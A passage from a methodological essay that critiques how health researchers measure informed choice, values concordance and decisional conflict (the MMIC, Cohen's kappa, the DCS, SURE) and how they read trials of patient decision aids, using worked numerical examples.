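The timing of the preference question also matters. Before they saw the surgeon, 38% to 39% of patients in the trial had no clear preference, and afterwards only 10% to 11% were unsure. The surgeon may have helped them work out what they wanted, or may have recommended a treatment that they then said they preferred. A match between the later preference and the treatment would not show which of these had happened.

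The calculation needs a separate rule for patients who remain unsure. Researchers in a Danish trial, *Effect of an in-consult patient decision aid on decisional quality and involvement*, counted these patients as mismatched whatever treatment they received. This makes sense if the aim is for every patient to reach a clear preference before treatment. But a patient who thinks two treatments are about equally good may answer "unsure" and be content with either. The researchers also describe patients as well informed if they score *above* 60%, which, taken literally, requires four correct answers out of five instead of three.

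Like the MMIC, the measure usually gives a single percentage that is hard to interpret alone. In *Assessing the quality of shared decision making for elective orthopedic surgery*, a survey of patients at four hospitals, 70% of those who had a joint replaced met the standard, compared with 41% of those who had spine surgery. The spine patients may have been less sure about surgery, or they may have faced harder questions. The Danish researchers make such results clearer by sorting the patients who fall short into those who lacked knowledge, those whose treatment did not match their preference, and those with both problems.

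### How two methods can disagree

Suppose the knee patient rates pain relief 9 out of 10 and avoiding surgery 6 out of 10. She says she prefers physiotherapy and she gets it, so her choice is concordant under a direct match.

Now suppose that researchers at her hospital use a regression. They have found that the following formula best predicts which patients have surgery (the numbers are invented):

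log-odds of surgery = −2 + 0.5 × relief − 0.3 × avoidance

The *log-odds* are the logarithm of the odds, so a value of zero means an even chance and a positive value means that surgery is more likely than not. For her ratings, the formula gives

−2 + (0.5 × 9) − (0.3 × 6) = 0.7

The researchers convert this to a probability of surgery, e^0.7 / (1 + e^0.7), which is about 67%. Because the model predicts surgery and she had physiotherapy, her choice is discordant.

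At another hospital, where surgeons operate less often, researchers might have found the same weights for the two goals but a constant of −3. Her log-odds would then be −0.3, a 43% probability of surgery. The model would predict physiotherapy, so her choice of physiotherapy would be concordant.

Nothing about the woman has changed. The regression uses local practice as its standard, because researchers estimate every number in its formula from the treatments local patients received. At the first hospital, her result means that most people with her ratings had surgery there. They may have had it because it suited them, because they did not understand the alternatives, or because the surgeons recommended it to nearly everyone.

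This can produce a high score at a hospital that ignores patients' goals. Suppose its surgeons operate on 90% of patients regardless of what they want. Since the ratings do not help predict treatment, the model predicts surgery for everyone, and 90% of patients "match". If another hospital also ignores patients' goals but operates on 60% of them, it scores 60%. Sepucha and colleagues acknowledge that the score reflects how well the model fits the observed data, and they interpret it for groups of patients, not individuals. They take higher scores to mean that a group is better at matching treatments to goals, but these two hospitals differ only in how often they operate.

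A partial remedy would be to estimate the weights from well-informed patients who had a real choice, and use those weights to assess everyone else. The breast cancer research gives some reason to think this could work. Sepucha and her co-authors cite a study of newly diagnosed women who had used a decision aid, 98% of whom knew that survival was the same after either operation. The same three goals predicted treatment in that group as in their own sample, where only 57% knew this. With these weights, the standard would be how informed patients choose, which is easier to defend, although an individual could still have good reasons to choose differently.

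A score avoids the dependence on local practice altogether. Suppose that surgery has an 80% chance of relieving the knee patient's pain and physiotherapy has a 30% chance. Researchers multiply each goal's rating by how well the treatment achieves it, and add up the results:

- Surgery scores (9 × 0.8) + (6 × 0) = 7.2.
- Physiotherapy scores (9 × 0.3) + (6 × 1) = 8.7.

Physiotherapy has the higher score, so her choice is concordant at both hospitals. But the result now depends on the researchers' estimates and on their decision to add the goals up in this way. If physiotherapy had only a 10% chance of relieving her pain, its score would be 6.9, and her choice would be discordant. Multicriteria decision analysis is a more elaborate form of the same arithmetic.

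Researchers can also calculate an expected choice from a ranking, without estimates of how well the treatments work. *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, a 2024 study of a hypothetical choice between surgery and a form of radiotherapy, did this for some participants using the feature each person ranked as most important. If that feature favoured surgery, the researchers expected the person to prefer surgery. If the top feature was a high chance of survival, they used the feature ranked second. This method is simple and transparent, but it ignores lower-ranked features, so three moderately important reasons for radiotherapy cannot outweigh one higher-ranked reason for surgery. The researchers also devised the measure after collecting their data, so its results need confirmation from a study that planned it in advance.

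### Agreement by chance

Even a high percentage of direct matches can mean very little. The Romanian study *Attitude, knowledge and informed choice towards prenatal screening for Down Syndrome* provides a good example. Leaving out the women with neutral attitudes, it gives these counts:

| Attitude to the test | Took a test | Declined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 186 | 31 | 217 |
| Negative | 0 | 2 | 2 |
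| Total | 186 | 33 | 219 |

The 188 matches mentioned earlier (186 + 2) make up 85.8% of these 219 women. (The article also reports that 188 women made an uninformed choice, but that is a different group that happens to be the same size.) Almost everyone liked the test and most women took it, so there would have been many matches even if attitudes had no effect on behaviour. The high match rate is therefore not strong evidence that women acted on their values.

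If attitude and behaviour were unrelated, the share of women who liked the test and took it would be 217/219 × 186/219, or about 84.2%. The share who disliked it and declined would be 2/219 × 33/219, or about 0.1%. Chance alone would therefore produce matches for about 84.3% of women, or about 185 women, which is about three fewer than the study found.

*Cohen's kappa* is a common way of correcting for this. It measures how far the observed agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the most it could exceed chance:

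κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. For the Romanian women, kappa is (0.858 − 0.843) / (1 − 0.843), or about 0.10.

The same calculation for three other sets of results shows that the raw percentage provides little information. The figures for the two Decision Quality Instruments are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

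| Comparison | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude and uptake, Romanian prenatal screening | 86% | 84% | 0.10 |
| Attitude and intention, German mammography survey | 86% | 80% | 0.32 |
| Goals and treatment, hip or knee osteoarthritis | 73% | 54% | 0.4 |
| Goals and treatment, early breast cancer | 89% | 59% | 0.7 |

The Romanian and German studies have almost the same raw agreement, but the German one provides much better evidence that attitudes and choices go together, because more of the women disliked the test or planned not to have it. The osteoarthritis study has the lowest raw agreement of the four but a higher kappa than either screening study. However, the kappas for the two instruments are probably somewhat too high, because Sepucha and her co-authors tested each model on the patients they had used to build it, and a model usually fits those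 patients better than it fits new ones.

Kappa is also hard to interpret when nearly everyone gives the same answer. With 217 women in favour of the test, two against it and 186 who took it, the number of matches had to fall between 184 and 188. The Romanian study had the highest possible number of matches, and therefore the highest possible kappa, which was only 0.10. A low kappa in such a study shows that too few women had a negative attitude to find out whether attitudes made a difference, not that women acted against their values.

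Neither number gives much information about the 31 women who liked the test but declined it, perhaps the most interesting group. The Romanian state does not pay for these tests, so some of the women may have been unable to afford one.

### Choosing what to ask

Another problem is that the Romanian researchers questioned the women three or four days after the birth, long after most had decided about the test. A woman who had taken it and had a healthy baby had good reason to describe it favourably. Even before a test, someone who has just decided to have it is unlikely to call it harmful. An overall attitude is so closely tied to the choice itself that a match is nearly guaranteed, and correcting for chance cannot solve this.

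Asking which treatment a patient prefers is even closer to asking about the choice itself. Comparing her answer directly with the treatment she received shows when she wanted a new knee and did not get one, which her hospital ought to know. But it does not show whether surgery suits her, since she may have misunderstood how long recovery takes.

Separate ratings can reveal that kind of mistake because they are less directly tied to the decision. A patient may say she wants surgery but also that avoiding a long recovery matters more to her than anything else. But ratings are useful only if people's answers differ. In the osteoarthritis survey, 71% of patients gave pain relief the maximum of 10, and 77% gave the maximum to not being limited in what they can do. A patient who gives 10 to both relieving pain and avoiding surgery still has to choose between them, and her ratings don't show which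 she would give up.

The ratings that best predict treatment tend to be those that nearly name it. "Avoid surgery" was one of the two useful goals in the osteoarthritis model. In the breast cancer model, two of the three useful goals were to keep the breast and to remove it for peace of mind, which nearly restate the choice between lumpectomy and mastectomy. About 11% of women skipped the question on removing the breast, and 94% of those women had had a lumpectomy, perhaps because the question made little sense to someone who had kept her breast. Sepucha and colleagues point out that the two goals are not redundant, since their correlation is only moderate (−0.46). Even so, part of the 89% agreement probably comes from asking women, in slightly different words, which operation they wanted.

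If researchers remove questions close to the choice, they risk leaving out what mattered most. They can include only a short list of goals, chosen in advance. Sepucha and her co-authors deliberately left out some influences on the breast cancer decision, such as what the woman's spouse wanted, to concentrate on the main tradeoffs between the two operations. None of the seven osteoarthritis goals covers the knee patient's need to be at home to look after her husband. She could express it only indirectly, by giving a high rating to avoiding a long recovery. If she rates her own feelings about recovery instead, the model may classify her choice of physiotherapy as a mistake.

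For this reason, it is better to ask for both an overall preference and separate ratings than to rely on either alone. If they agree, that is some evidence that the patient's preference rests on what she cares about. If they conflict, she may have misunderstood a treatment, or the researchers may have left out something important. The answers don't show which, so someone has to ask her. Sepucha and colleagues suggest that patients could fill in the osteoarthritis questionnaire before seeing the surgeon, so that they can discuss their goals and the gaps in their knowledge at the visit. In the knee patient's case, the surgeon could learn about her husband by asking one question.

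## Validation studies of the instruments

Researchers usually look for a measure that others have *validated*. For example, *Decision-Making in Refractory Overactive Bladder* tested a decision aid and measured its success with "the validated Decisional Conflict Scale". But a questionnaire can be called validated after passing any of several quite different tests.

- *Internal consistency* is how closely the answers to related questions go together. A patient who says she feels sure what to choose should usually also say that she is clear about the best choice.
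- *Test-retest reliability* is how closely people's answers match when they fill in the same questionnaire again. A patient who rates avoiding surgery 9 out of 10 today should give a similar rating in two weeks, if nothing has happened in between.
- *Content validity* is how well the questions cover the subject. A knowledge test on knee replacement lacks it if no question mentions complications.
- *Construct validity* is whether scores relate to other things as theory predicts. People who keep putting off a decision should score higher for uncertainty than people who have made one.
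- *Criterion validity* is whether scores agree with a trusted, independent standard. An engineer can check a home blood-pressure monitor against a hospital instrument.

A questionnaire can be reliable and still measure the wrong thing. Questions about how much a patient likes her surgeon might get consistent answers, but they would not show what she knows about surgery.

Researchers usually report internal consistency as *Cronbach's alpha*. If answers to each question vary by about the same amount, it is

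α = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

where k is the number of questions and r is the average correlation between any two of them. Many researchers want an alpha of at least 0.7. Longer questionnaires reach it more easily. With an average correlation of only 0.25, 16 questions have an alpha of about 0.84, while four questions have an alpha of about 0.57.

### The Decisional Conflict Scale

Decisional conflict is a state of uncertainty about what to do. According to *Item response theory analysis and properties of decisional conflict scales*, the Decisional Conflict Scale (DCS) is the only known instrument that measures it in health and social research. The usual version has 16 statements in five subscales.

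| Subscale | Statements | What the patient agrees or disagrees with, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | 3 | She knows the benefits of each option |
| Values clarity | 3 | She is clear about which benefits matter most to her |
| Support | 3 | She is choosing without pressure from others |
| Uncertainty | 3 | She feels sure about what to choose |
| Effective decision | 4 | She expects to stick with her decision |

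Researchers give the effective decision subscale only to people who have already decided. Each answer scores from 0 for "strongly agree" to 4 for "strongly disagree", and researchers convert the total to a scale from 0 to 100:

DCS score = (sum of the 16 answers / 16) × 25

A higher score means more conflict. Researchers calculate each subscale in the same way, dividing by its own number of statements.

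In her manual, O'Connor links scores below 25 with carrying out a decision, and scores above 37.5 with delaying it or feeling unsure about carrying it out. A patient who answers "agree" to everything scores exactly 25. If she answers "agree" to half the statements and "neither agree nor disagree" to the other half, she scores 37.5. One more neutral answer takes her over the threshold, even though she hasn't disagreed with anything.

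Other researchers use the thresholds differently. *Decision-Making Readiness and Its Influencing Factors Among Lung Cancer Patients Receiving Chemotherapy* treats any score above 25 as a sign of conflict, although O'Connor does not link scores between 25 and 37.5 with either carrying out or delaying a decision. Under the paper's rule, a patient who agrees with 15 statements and is neutral about one would be classified as having decisional conflict.

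O'Connor first tested the decisional conflict scale on 909 people deciding about a flu vaccination or breast cancer screening. Some of them filled it in again two weeks later, and *Validation of a decisional conflict scale* gives a test-retest coefficient of 0.81. O'Connor's manual reports that people who delay decisions score higher than people who make them, with effect sizes of 0.4 to 0.8, which researchers usually consider small to large.

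The DCS has since become widely used. *Decisional Conflict Scale Use over 20 Years* (2019) covers 394 articles and lists translations into 13 languages. But most of these studies do not report at what stage of the decision people filled in the scale, which makes their scores hard to interpret. A score of 40 would be unremarkable on the day the knee patient first hears about surgery but worrying on the morning of the operation.

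### The four-question version

Doctors rarely have time for 16 statements, so they can use a short version called SURE (O'Connor and Legare, 2008, *The SURE Test*). The patient answers yes or no to four questions: whether she feels sure about the best choice, knows the benefits and risks, is clear about which of them matter most to her, and has enough support and advice. Each yes scores one point, and any score below four indicates decisional conflict.

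An NHS England form introduces the test to patients as questions about "the decision we collectively made", but none of the four questions covers whether the patient and doctor made the decision together.

O'Connor's manual reports the SURE scores of 1,474 patients whose care included a video decision aid. Of those who answered yes to all four questions, 96% had chosen a treatment, compared with 54% to 66% of those with lower scores. The number of "no" answers made little difference, since about two-thirds had chosen a treatment both among patients with one "no" and among the 20 with four.

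*Screening for decisional conflict in clinical practice*, by Ferron Parayre, Labrecque and colleagues, compared SURE with the full Decisional Conflict Scale (DCS) in 654 patients who had seen a doctor about an acute respiratory infection and might need antibiotics. The "gold standard" for conflict was a DCS score above 37.5. About 34 patients (5.2%) met it, and SURE identified about 32 of them. SURE also flagged about 63 patients who did not meet it, so only about a third of the patients it flagged had conflict by this standard. This is acceptable for a quick first check, since the doctor can then talk with the patient.

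SURE did much worse with parents who were making a health decision for their child. In *SURE Test Accuracy for Decisional Conflict Screening among Parents Making Decisions* (2019), 185 parents filled in both SURE and the DCS, and SURE identified only 32% of those with conflict. The average DCS score was 4.2 out of 100, so most parents reported hardly any conflict.

These studies are the closest the field comes to testing criterion validity, but their criterion is another questionnaire about the same feelings. Good agreement would show that doctors can use SURE in place of the DCS, but not that either identifies people who are making a poor decision.

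### The original test of the MMIC

*The multi-dimensional measure of informed choice* (2002) also used the DCS to validate the MMIC, in 225 pregnant women at two British hospitals. The women filled in the MMIC before a blood test for Down syndrome and the DCS six weeks later. Alpha was 0.68 for the knowledge questions and 0.78 for the attitude scale. The lower figure is not a serious problem, because a woman can know which conditions the test covers without knowing how often it is wrong.

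Women whose choice the MMIC classified as informed later rated their decision as more informed, better supported and of higher quality than the other women did. The researchers took this as evidence of *predictive validity*, meaning that a measure predicts a later result it should predict. MMIC results were not associated with anxiety, which suggests that the MMIC measures something other than worry.

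This is useful evidence, but every woman in the study had taken the test and received a low-risk result. Only four of the MMIC's eight combinations were therefore possible, and only one of those counts as informed. The study does not show whether the measure works for women who decline a test, whose choices people are most likely to question. Because both groups received low-risk results, the result cannot explain the difference between them, but the difference might not have appeared among women who received high-risk results.

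The later ratings also measured feelings, so they show that women who knew more and acted on their attitudes tended to feel better about the decision, but not that the test suited them.

Researchers have also tested a simplified version for people who read less well. *Development of a measure of informed choice* reports on 79 pregnant women, only 33 of whom had lower levels of education.

### How much testing the measures have had

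Sprosen and colleagues give the fullest overview of this research, bringing together 16 systematic reviews. Fifteen of the reviews list their studies, which number 456 after duplicates are removed. Alpha ranges from 0.78 to 0.92 for the Decisional Conflict Scale (DCS). For the Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice (MMIC), it ranges from 0.68 to 0.82 for knowledge and from 0.78 to 0.83 for attitudes. They list no test-retest figure for the MMIC.

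Most studies do not report on the reliability or validity of their measures. In two reviews, only 21% to 23% of studies reported on reliability and 6% to 16% on validity. Some of the others may have tested their measures and left out the results to save space, but readers then cannot judge the measures.

Ten of the 16 reviews note that researchers often invent a new measure instead of using an existing one. In the 86 trials that Sepucha and colleagues examined, 36 of the 59 knowledge tests were new. Researchers need some new knowledge tests, because questions about artificial knees can't be used in a trial on prostate cancer, but they have less reason to keep changing how they calculate whether a choice matches a patient's values.

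Even when researchers test their measures, they more often establish the properties that are easier to show. One review of 16 questionnaires on informed consent found that all were internally consistent, but only one met the standard for *divergent validity*, which requires evidence that a questionnaire does not simply measure something else. Sprosen and colleagues rated ten of the 16 reviews they examined as having a high risk of bias, mostly because the reviewers had not assessed the quality of the studies they included, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

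Six of the reviews recorded which parts of a decision researchers measured. "Process" here covers how the patient decided, including whether she felt informed and clear about her values, and whether she took part in the decision.

| Subject of the review | Studies | Process | Knowledge | Values concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision aid trials, 2003 | 33 | 18 | 20 | 1 |
| Cancer screening, 2006 | 36 | over 11 | 27 | 1 |
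| Decision aid trials, 2008 | 26 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Decision aid trials, 2013 | 86 | 61 | 60 | 13 |
| Reproductive genetic screening, 2015 | 33 | 25 | 33 | 17 |
| Decision aid trials, 2021 | 49 | 38 | 36 | 12 |

In every row, values concordance is measured least often, although most of the definitions require it. The rows overlap because the reviews of decision aid trials drew on successive editions of the same Cochrane review, but they suggest that researchers have begun to measure concordance more often. Reproductive screening is the exception, with about half of studies measuring concordance. Seventeen of those studies used the MMIC, which was designed for prenatal screening.

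Of the 86 trials that Sepucha and colleagues examined, 47 used the Decisional Conflict Scale (DCS). The scale also contributed to some of the concordance results. Some versions of the Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice (MMIC) required patients to feel clear about their values, and a score of 25 or less on the DCS values clarity subscale could meet this requirement. Sepucha and colleagues point out that a decision aid might improve concordance as measured this way simply by increasing knowledge and reducing decisional conflict.

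The most thoroughly tested instrument therefore measures how people feel about deciding. Values concordance is the part of informed choice closest to reflective endorsement, but researchers have tested measures of it far less and disagree about how to calculate it. One likely reason they have tested these measures less is that the same 16 statements about how people feel can be used for a vaccination, a knee operation or a cancer treatment, while measuring concordance requires a new list of goals and a new calculation for each decision.

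### Feeling informed and being informed

This matters more because people who feel informed often are not. For *How does feeling informed relate to being informed?*, Sepucha, Fagerlin and colleagues (2010) surveyed 2,575 US adults aged 40 and over who had made one of nine common decisions about medication, cancer screening or surgery in the previous two years. Respondents rated how informed they felt and answered factual questions about the decision.

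According to the oncology news site ecancer, the survey implies that people with the least income and education are the most likely to feel they have enough information. Earlier studies had suggested that this is because people who know more are also more aware of what they do not know. ecancer advises doctors to check what patients understand instead of relying on what they say they understand.

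The same problem affects the DCS. Suppose the knee patient wrongly believes that an artificial joint lasts forever and that she will walk normally within a week. Her family supports her, surgery seems the obvious choice to her, and she strongly agrees with all 16 statements.

Her neighbour has learned every relevant fact. She badly wants to walk in the hills again, but she is nearly as keen to avoid a long recovery. She has provisionally chosen surgery and still finds the decision very hard. These are her invented answers next to the knee patient's:

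| Subscale | Misinformed and confident: sum | Score | Informed and torn: sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Values clarity | 0 | 0 | 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 | 42 |
| Support | 0 | 0 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 25 |
| Uncertainty | 0 | 0 | 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 | 83 |
| Effective decision | 0 | 0 | 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 | 44 |
| **Total** | **0** | **0** | **25** | **39** |

The knee patient has the best possible score even though she has misunderstood the operation, while her neighbour, who understands it perfectly, scores above the threshold of 37.5. The knee patient's decision also counts as better on the effective decision subscale, where O'Connor's manual describes a score of 0 as a "good decision" and 100 as a "bad decision".

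If a nurse corrects the knee patient's mistakes, the patient may start to have doubts and her DCS score may rise. If a salesman instead tells her not to worry, her score could stay at 0. A researcher who looked only at the DCS would conclude that the nurse's correction had done harm.

### The case for the Decisional Conflict Scale

Defenders of the DCS can reply that it shouldn't be expected to detect whether a patient is misinformed, because O'Connor defines it as a measure of *personal perceptions*. Researchers can add a knowledge test, as many do, and they will then find out that the knee patient is misinformed.

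O'Connor also acknowledges that some decisions are hard for anyone. She separates this difficulty from three causes of uncertainty that a hospital can address: feeling uninformed, being unclear about one's values, and lacking support or being under pressure. For example, the neighbour's subscales show that she already feels fully informed, so another leaflet is unlikely to help her, but she might welcome a long talk about what she would be giving up.

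Patients' answers to the SURE questions provide some evidence for this distinction. Among 204 men with prostate cancer, 96% said they knew the benefits and risks and 90% were clear about which mattered most, but only 59% felt sure about the best choice. Since 41% did not feel sure and at most 14% felt uninformed or unclear, at least 27% felt informed and clear but still did not feel sure.

There is also evidence that decisional conflict has consequences. O'Connor cites a master's thesis by Qiao Sun, which found that for each additional unit on the DCS, people were 59 times more likely to change their minds, 23 times more likely to delay, five times more likely to express regret and three times more likely to fail a knowledge test. These are presumably odds ratios, because 59 times even a 5% chance would exceed 100%. The unit is probably one point on the older 1-to-5 scale, which equals 25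 points on the 0-to-100 scale. In another study that O'Connor cites, patients with higher scores were more likely to blame their doctor for a bad outcome.

These findings are a good reason to use the DCS to find patients who want help, but a weaker reason to use it to judge their decisions. Delay can be sensible, particularly for the knee patient, who can still have the operation next year, and people may change their minds because they have thought again. The link with knowledge is the most relevant to the misinformed patient, but it comes from an unpublished thesis, and even with a link across the whole group, many people could be confident and wrong.

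Looking at the subscales separately does not fully solve the problem of the torn patient either. One of the three values clarity statements is that the patient is clear whether the benefits or the risks are more important to her. An earlier wording, which UC San Diego reproduces, says that it is hard to decide between them. If a torn patient knows exactly what she cares about but finds the two sides almost equal, her answer will count as a lack of clarity.

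Some subscales are also unreliable. In *The influence of spirituality on decision-making in palliative care outpatients*, a study of 95 patients, alpha was 0.85 for the whole DCS but only 0.51 for uncertainty and 0.42 for support. A researcher who saw only the first figure would miss how weakly the answers within these two subscales were related.

### No independent record of a person's values

Researchers can check the knee patient's knowledge against outside records. If she says that 40 in 100 people have a serious complication after the operation, they can look up the rate and mark her answer wrong. They have no record of how much she really cares about avoiding surgery, so they can't check her rating of 9 out of 10 in the same way.

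Researchers could compare a patient's rating with her choice, but whether the choice matches her values is what they are trying to find out. Her husband could say what matters to her, but he would be guessing. A long interview might reveal things the questionnaire missed, and would often be the better evidence, but it would still depend on what she said that day and how the interviewer asked.

Studies of concordance measures therefore rely on other kinds of evidence. Sepucha and colleagues report that the Decision Quality Instruments generally meet standards for test-retest reliability, content validity, and discriminant validity. These tests are worthwhile, but none compares a patient's ratings with her true values.

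Test-retest reliability is particularly hard to interpret when people are thinking a decision over. Suppose the knee patient rates avoiding surgery 9 on Monday and 5 two weeks later. The change may be an error, because the question is a poor one that produces almost random answers, or it may be the result of reflection, because she talked to a friend who had the operation and realised that she minds surgery less than she thought. A researcher who sees only the two numbers cannot tell which it was, although asking the patient what happened in between would help.

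Researchers can still make specific predictions about how a good measure should behave. The knee patient's ratings should stay about the same if researchers only reverse the order of the questions, but they should be able to change when she learns something important about recovery. Well-informed patients' ratings should also help predict which treatment they choose. Researchers have good reason to reject a measure that fails such tests, but one that passes them all may still leave out what the patient cares about most, for example if its list of goals doesn't mention her husband.

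## Randomised trials of decision aids against usual care

Researchers have used these imperfect measures in more than 200 randomised trials of decision aids. In a typical trial, they randomly assign patients to a decision aid or to usual care and later compare the two groups' scores. Because the assignment is random, the groups should start out alike in education, health and enthusiasm for treatment. If their scores differ by a lot, the aid is the most likely explanation.

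### The Cochrane review

Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical research, published the latest edition of *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* in 2024. The review includes 209 trials from a search up to March 2022, covering 107,698 participants and 71 different decisions. Nine of the trials were about joint replacement, the decision the knee patient faces. "Usual care" could mean a general leaflet, a summary of medical guidelines, material on another topic or nothing at all, so some aids were tested against much stronger alternatives than others.

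| Outcome | Trials | Participants | Decision aid compared with usual care (95% confidence interval) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice matches informed values | 21 | 9,377 | 1.75 times as many people (1.44 to 2.13) | Moderate |
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 107 | 25,492 | 11.9 points higher (10.6 to 13.2) | High |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 25 | 7,796 | 1.94 times as many people (1.61 to 2.34) | High |
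| DCS, informed subscale | 58 | 12,104 | 10.0 points lower (7.7 to 12.3) | High |
| DCS, values clarity subscale | 55 | 11,880 | 7.9 points lower (6.0 to 9.7) | High |
| Patient left the decision to the clinician | 21 | 4,348 | 0.72 times as many people (0.59 to 0.88) | High |

Twelve points out of 100 is about one more correct answer on an eight-question test. On either DCS subscale, moving one step on one statement, for example from "neither agree nor disagree" to "agree", lowers the score by about 8 points. Patients with an aid moved roughly that far on average. Using an aid during a consultation made it about a minute and a half longer.

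The result on concordance comes from only 10% of the trials and 9% of the participants. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health*, a summary for the public, gives this as the reason for rating the certainty of the result as only moderate. If researchers were more likely to report concordance when the aid had improved it, the pooled result would be too high. The reviewers could not rule out such selective reporting, since 100 of the 209 trials gave too little information to judge it. They found that trials published since the previous edition had results in the same direction as the older ones.

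Munro and colleagues found that many decision aid trials use the MMIC to measure concordance, but it also requires adequate knowledge. The 75% increase could therefore reflect better knowledge, a better match between people's values and choices, or both. The pooled figure doesn't separate these effects, but some individual trials report enough detail to do so.

### Splitting informed choice into its parts

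For any group of people,

share who make an informed choice = share who know enough × share *of those people* whose choice matches their attitude

If 50% of people know enough and 80% of those people act on their attitudes, 40% make an informed choice. If a decision aid increases the proportion with enough knowledge to 75%, the proportion making an informed choice rises to 60%, even though people who know enough are no more likely than before to act on their attitudes.

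In *A decision aid to support informed choices about bowel cancer screening* (2010), Smith, Trevena and colleagues tested an aid for people with little formal education. They recruited 572 adults aged 55 to 64 from disadvantaged areas of New South Wales and posted each a kit for a faecal occult blood test, which detects hidden blood in the stool. About two-thirds also got the decision aid, an illustrated booklet with a values worksheet and a DVD. The others got the booklet from the government's screening programme. Interviewers phoned two weeks later to ask about knowledge and attitudes, and after three months the researchers checked laboratory records to see who had done the test.

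With the aid, 34% of people made an informed choice, compared with 12% without it. All of this gain came from greater knowledge. In the aid group 56% knew enough, compared with 19% of the control group. Among those who knew enough, 60% with the aid and 63% without it made choices that matched their attitudes. If the aid had raised knowledge by the same amount and left matching at 63%, about 35% would have made an informed choice, rather than 34%.

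The low rates of matching are partly due to the attitude threshold. Smith and colleagues split attitudes at the median, which was 27 on a scale from 6 to 30, so a person who scored 26 and did the test counted as acting against a "negative" attitude. The average attitude score was less than one point lower in the aid group (26.4 compared with 27.3), but the share of people with a "positive" attitude was 14 percentage points lower.

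As in the Romanian study, many people reported their attitude after they had acted on it. Of the 341 people who did the test, 232 had done it before the interviewer phoned.

*Effect of evidence based risk information on “informed choice” in colorectal cancer* (Steckelberg, Hülfenhaus and colleagues, 2011) reports a larger trial with 1,577 members of a German health insurance scheme, aged 50 to 75. Half got a 38-page brochure on the benefits and harms of bowel screening, and the other half got the official leaflet. The researchers sent a questionnaire on knowledge and attitudes after six weeks, and asked after six months whether people had been screened or planned to be.

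In the brochure group, 44% made an informed choice, compared with 13% in the leaflet group. The difference again came from knowledge, as 60% of the brochure group answered at least four of eight questions correctly, compared with 16% of the leaflet group. Among people who reached that score, choices matched attitudes for 74% with the brochure and 79% with the leaflet. These choices were mostly plans. About 72% of people in each group said they had been screened or intended to be, but insurance records for the six months after the trial began show a stool test for only 17% to 18% and a screening colonoscopy for 3% to 4%.

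In *Does an educational video for aneuploidy screening improve informed choice*, Lim and colleagues studied pregnant women in Singapore who were deciding whether to test for chromosome disorders such as Down syndrome. Half watched a 16-minute video before seeing the doctor, and the others only saw the doctor. Of the 226 women in the analysis, 70% of those who watched the video made an informed choice, compared with 54% of the others. The video group was also more likely to have good knowledge (81% compared with 61%), while choices matched attitudes for 84% of women in each group. More of the control group had a university degree (57% compared with 46%), and graduates did better in both groups, so the trial may slightly understate the effect of the video.

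When the researchers added deliberation to the requirements, the figures were 57% with the video and 48% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Women who watched the video were, if anything, slightly less likely to have deliberated (83% compared with 89%). They were also more anxious. The video evidently taught them about the tests, but there is no sign that it made them think longer about whether to have one.

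Maren Reder and Petra Kolip's German trial, *Does a decision aid improve informed choice in mammography screening?*, followed women for longer. They invited 7,400 women aged 50 and gave half of the 1,206 who took part an online aid in addition to the screening programme's brochure. The aid ended with an exercise in which each woman sorted the facts into reasons for and against screening and rated their importance.

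Just after using the aid, 62% of women made an informed choice, compared with 29% of the control group. Three months later, the figures were 40% and 30%. Some women had forgotten what they read, since the share of the aid group with adequate knowledge fell from 67% to 51%. The researchers had also switched from asking what women intended to do to asking whether they had been screened. A woman who wanted a mammogram but had not yet been given an appointment could therefore count as choosing in line with her values on the first question but not on the second.

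If a woman understood the facts when she decided, her decision was still informed even if she can't recall them three months later, so the drop in scores matters less than it appears to. But neither score measures what each woman knew when she decided, and the earlier one is probably too high because women received the aid and the questionnaire together and could answer with the text fresh in their minds.

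The table below gives the results of the four trials, with the decision aid figure before the control group figure in each pair. The last column is the share of informed choices divided by the share with adequate knowledge. This ratio is approximate for the mammography trial, because Reder and Kolip excluded undecided women from the share of informed choices but included them in the share with adequate knowledge.

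| Trial | Informed choice | Adequate knowledge | Choice matches attitude, among those who know enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel screening, Australia | 34% and 12% | 56% and 19% | 60% and 63% |
| Bowel screening, Germany | 44% and 13% | 60% and 16% | 74% and 79% |
| Prenatal video, Singapore | 70% and 54% | 81% and 61% | 86% and 88% |
| Mammography, Germany, just after the aid | 62% and 29% | 67% and 31% | 92% and 92% |
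| Mammography, Germany, three months later | 40% and 30% | 51% and 40% | 78% and 75% |

In the last column, the aid group is never more than about two points ahead, and in three rows it is slightly behind. Four trials are too few to establish what happened in the 21 that Cochrane pooled, and all four are about screening, which most people favour from the start. They are still a good reason not to read the pooled result as evidence that decision aids make people 75% more likely to act on their values.

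### Results with little room to improve

Aids may also fail to improve the match between choices and values because nearly all choices already match. *Effectiveness of Interactive Digital Decision Aids in Prenatal Screening Decision-making* (Wong, Asim and colleagues, 2023) reviewed eight trials with 2,981 participants and found only one that measured whether women's choices matched their values. In that trial, choices matched values for 94.2% of women with the aid and 92.7% without it (P = 0.64), so even a perfect aid could have added only 7.3 percentage points.

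A trial in which 93% of the control group already make choices that match their values cannot show whether an aid helps people act on those values, so a result like this does not show that the aid was useless. It also does not show that nearly all the women chose well, because chance alone might explain most of the matches, as in the Romanian study. To test the aid's effect, a trial would need to recruit people who are more divided or less sure, or use a measure that distinguishes weak reasons from strong ones.

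The starting level also affects the ratio. An increase by a factor of 1.75 is impossible if more than 57% of the control group already make a concordant choice, because the result would exceed 100%. Ratios make small gains look large when few people start out informed. Smith and colleagues mention an earlier bowel screening trial in which informed choices rose from 2% to 10%, and a mammography trial in which they rose from 49% to 74%. The bowel screening aid multiplied informed choices by five and the mammography aid by only 1.5, but the mammography aid led to about three times as many additional informed choices per hundred people.

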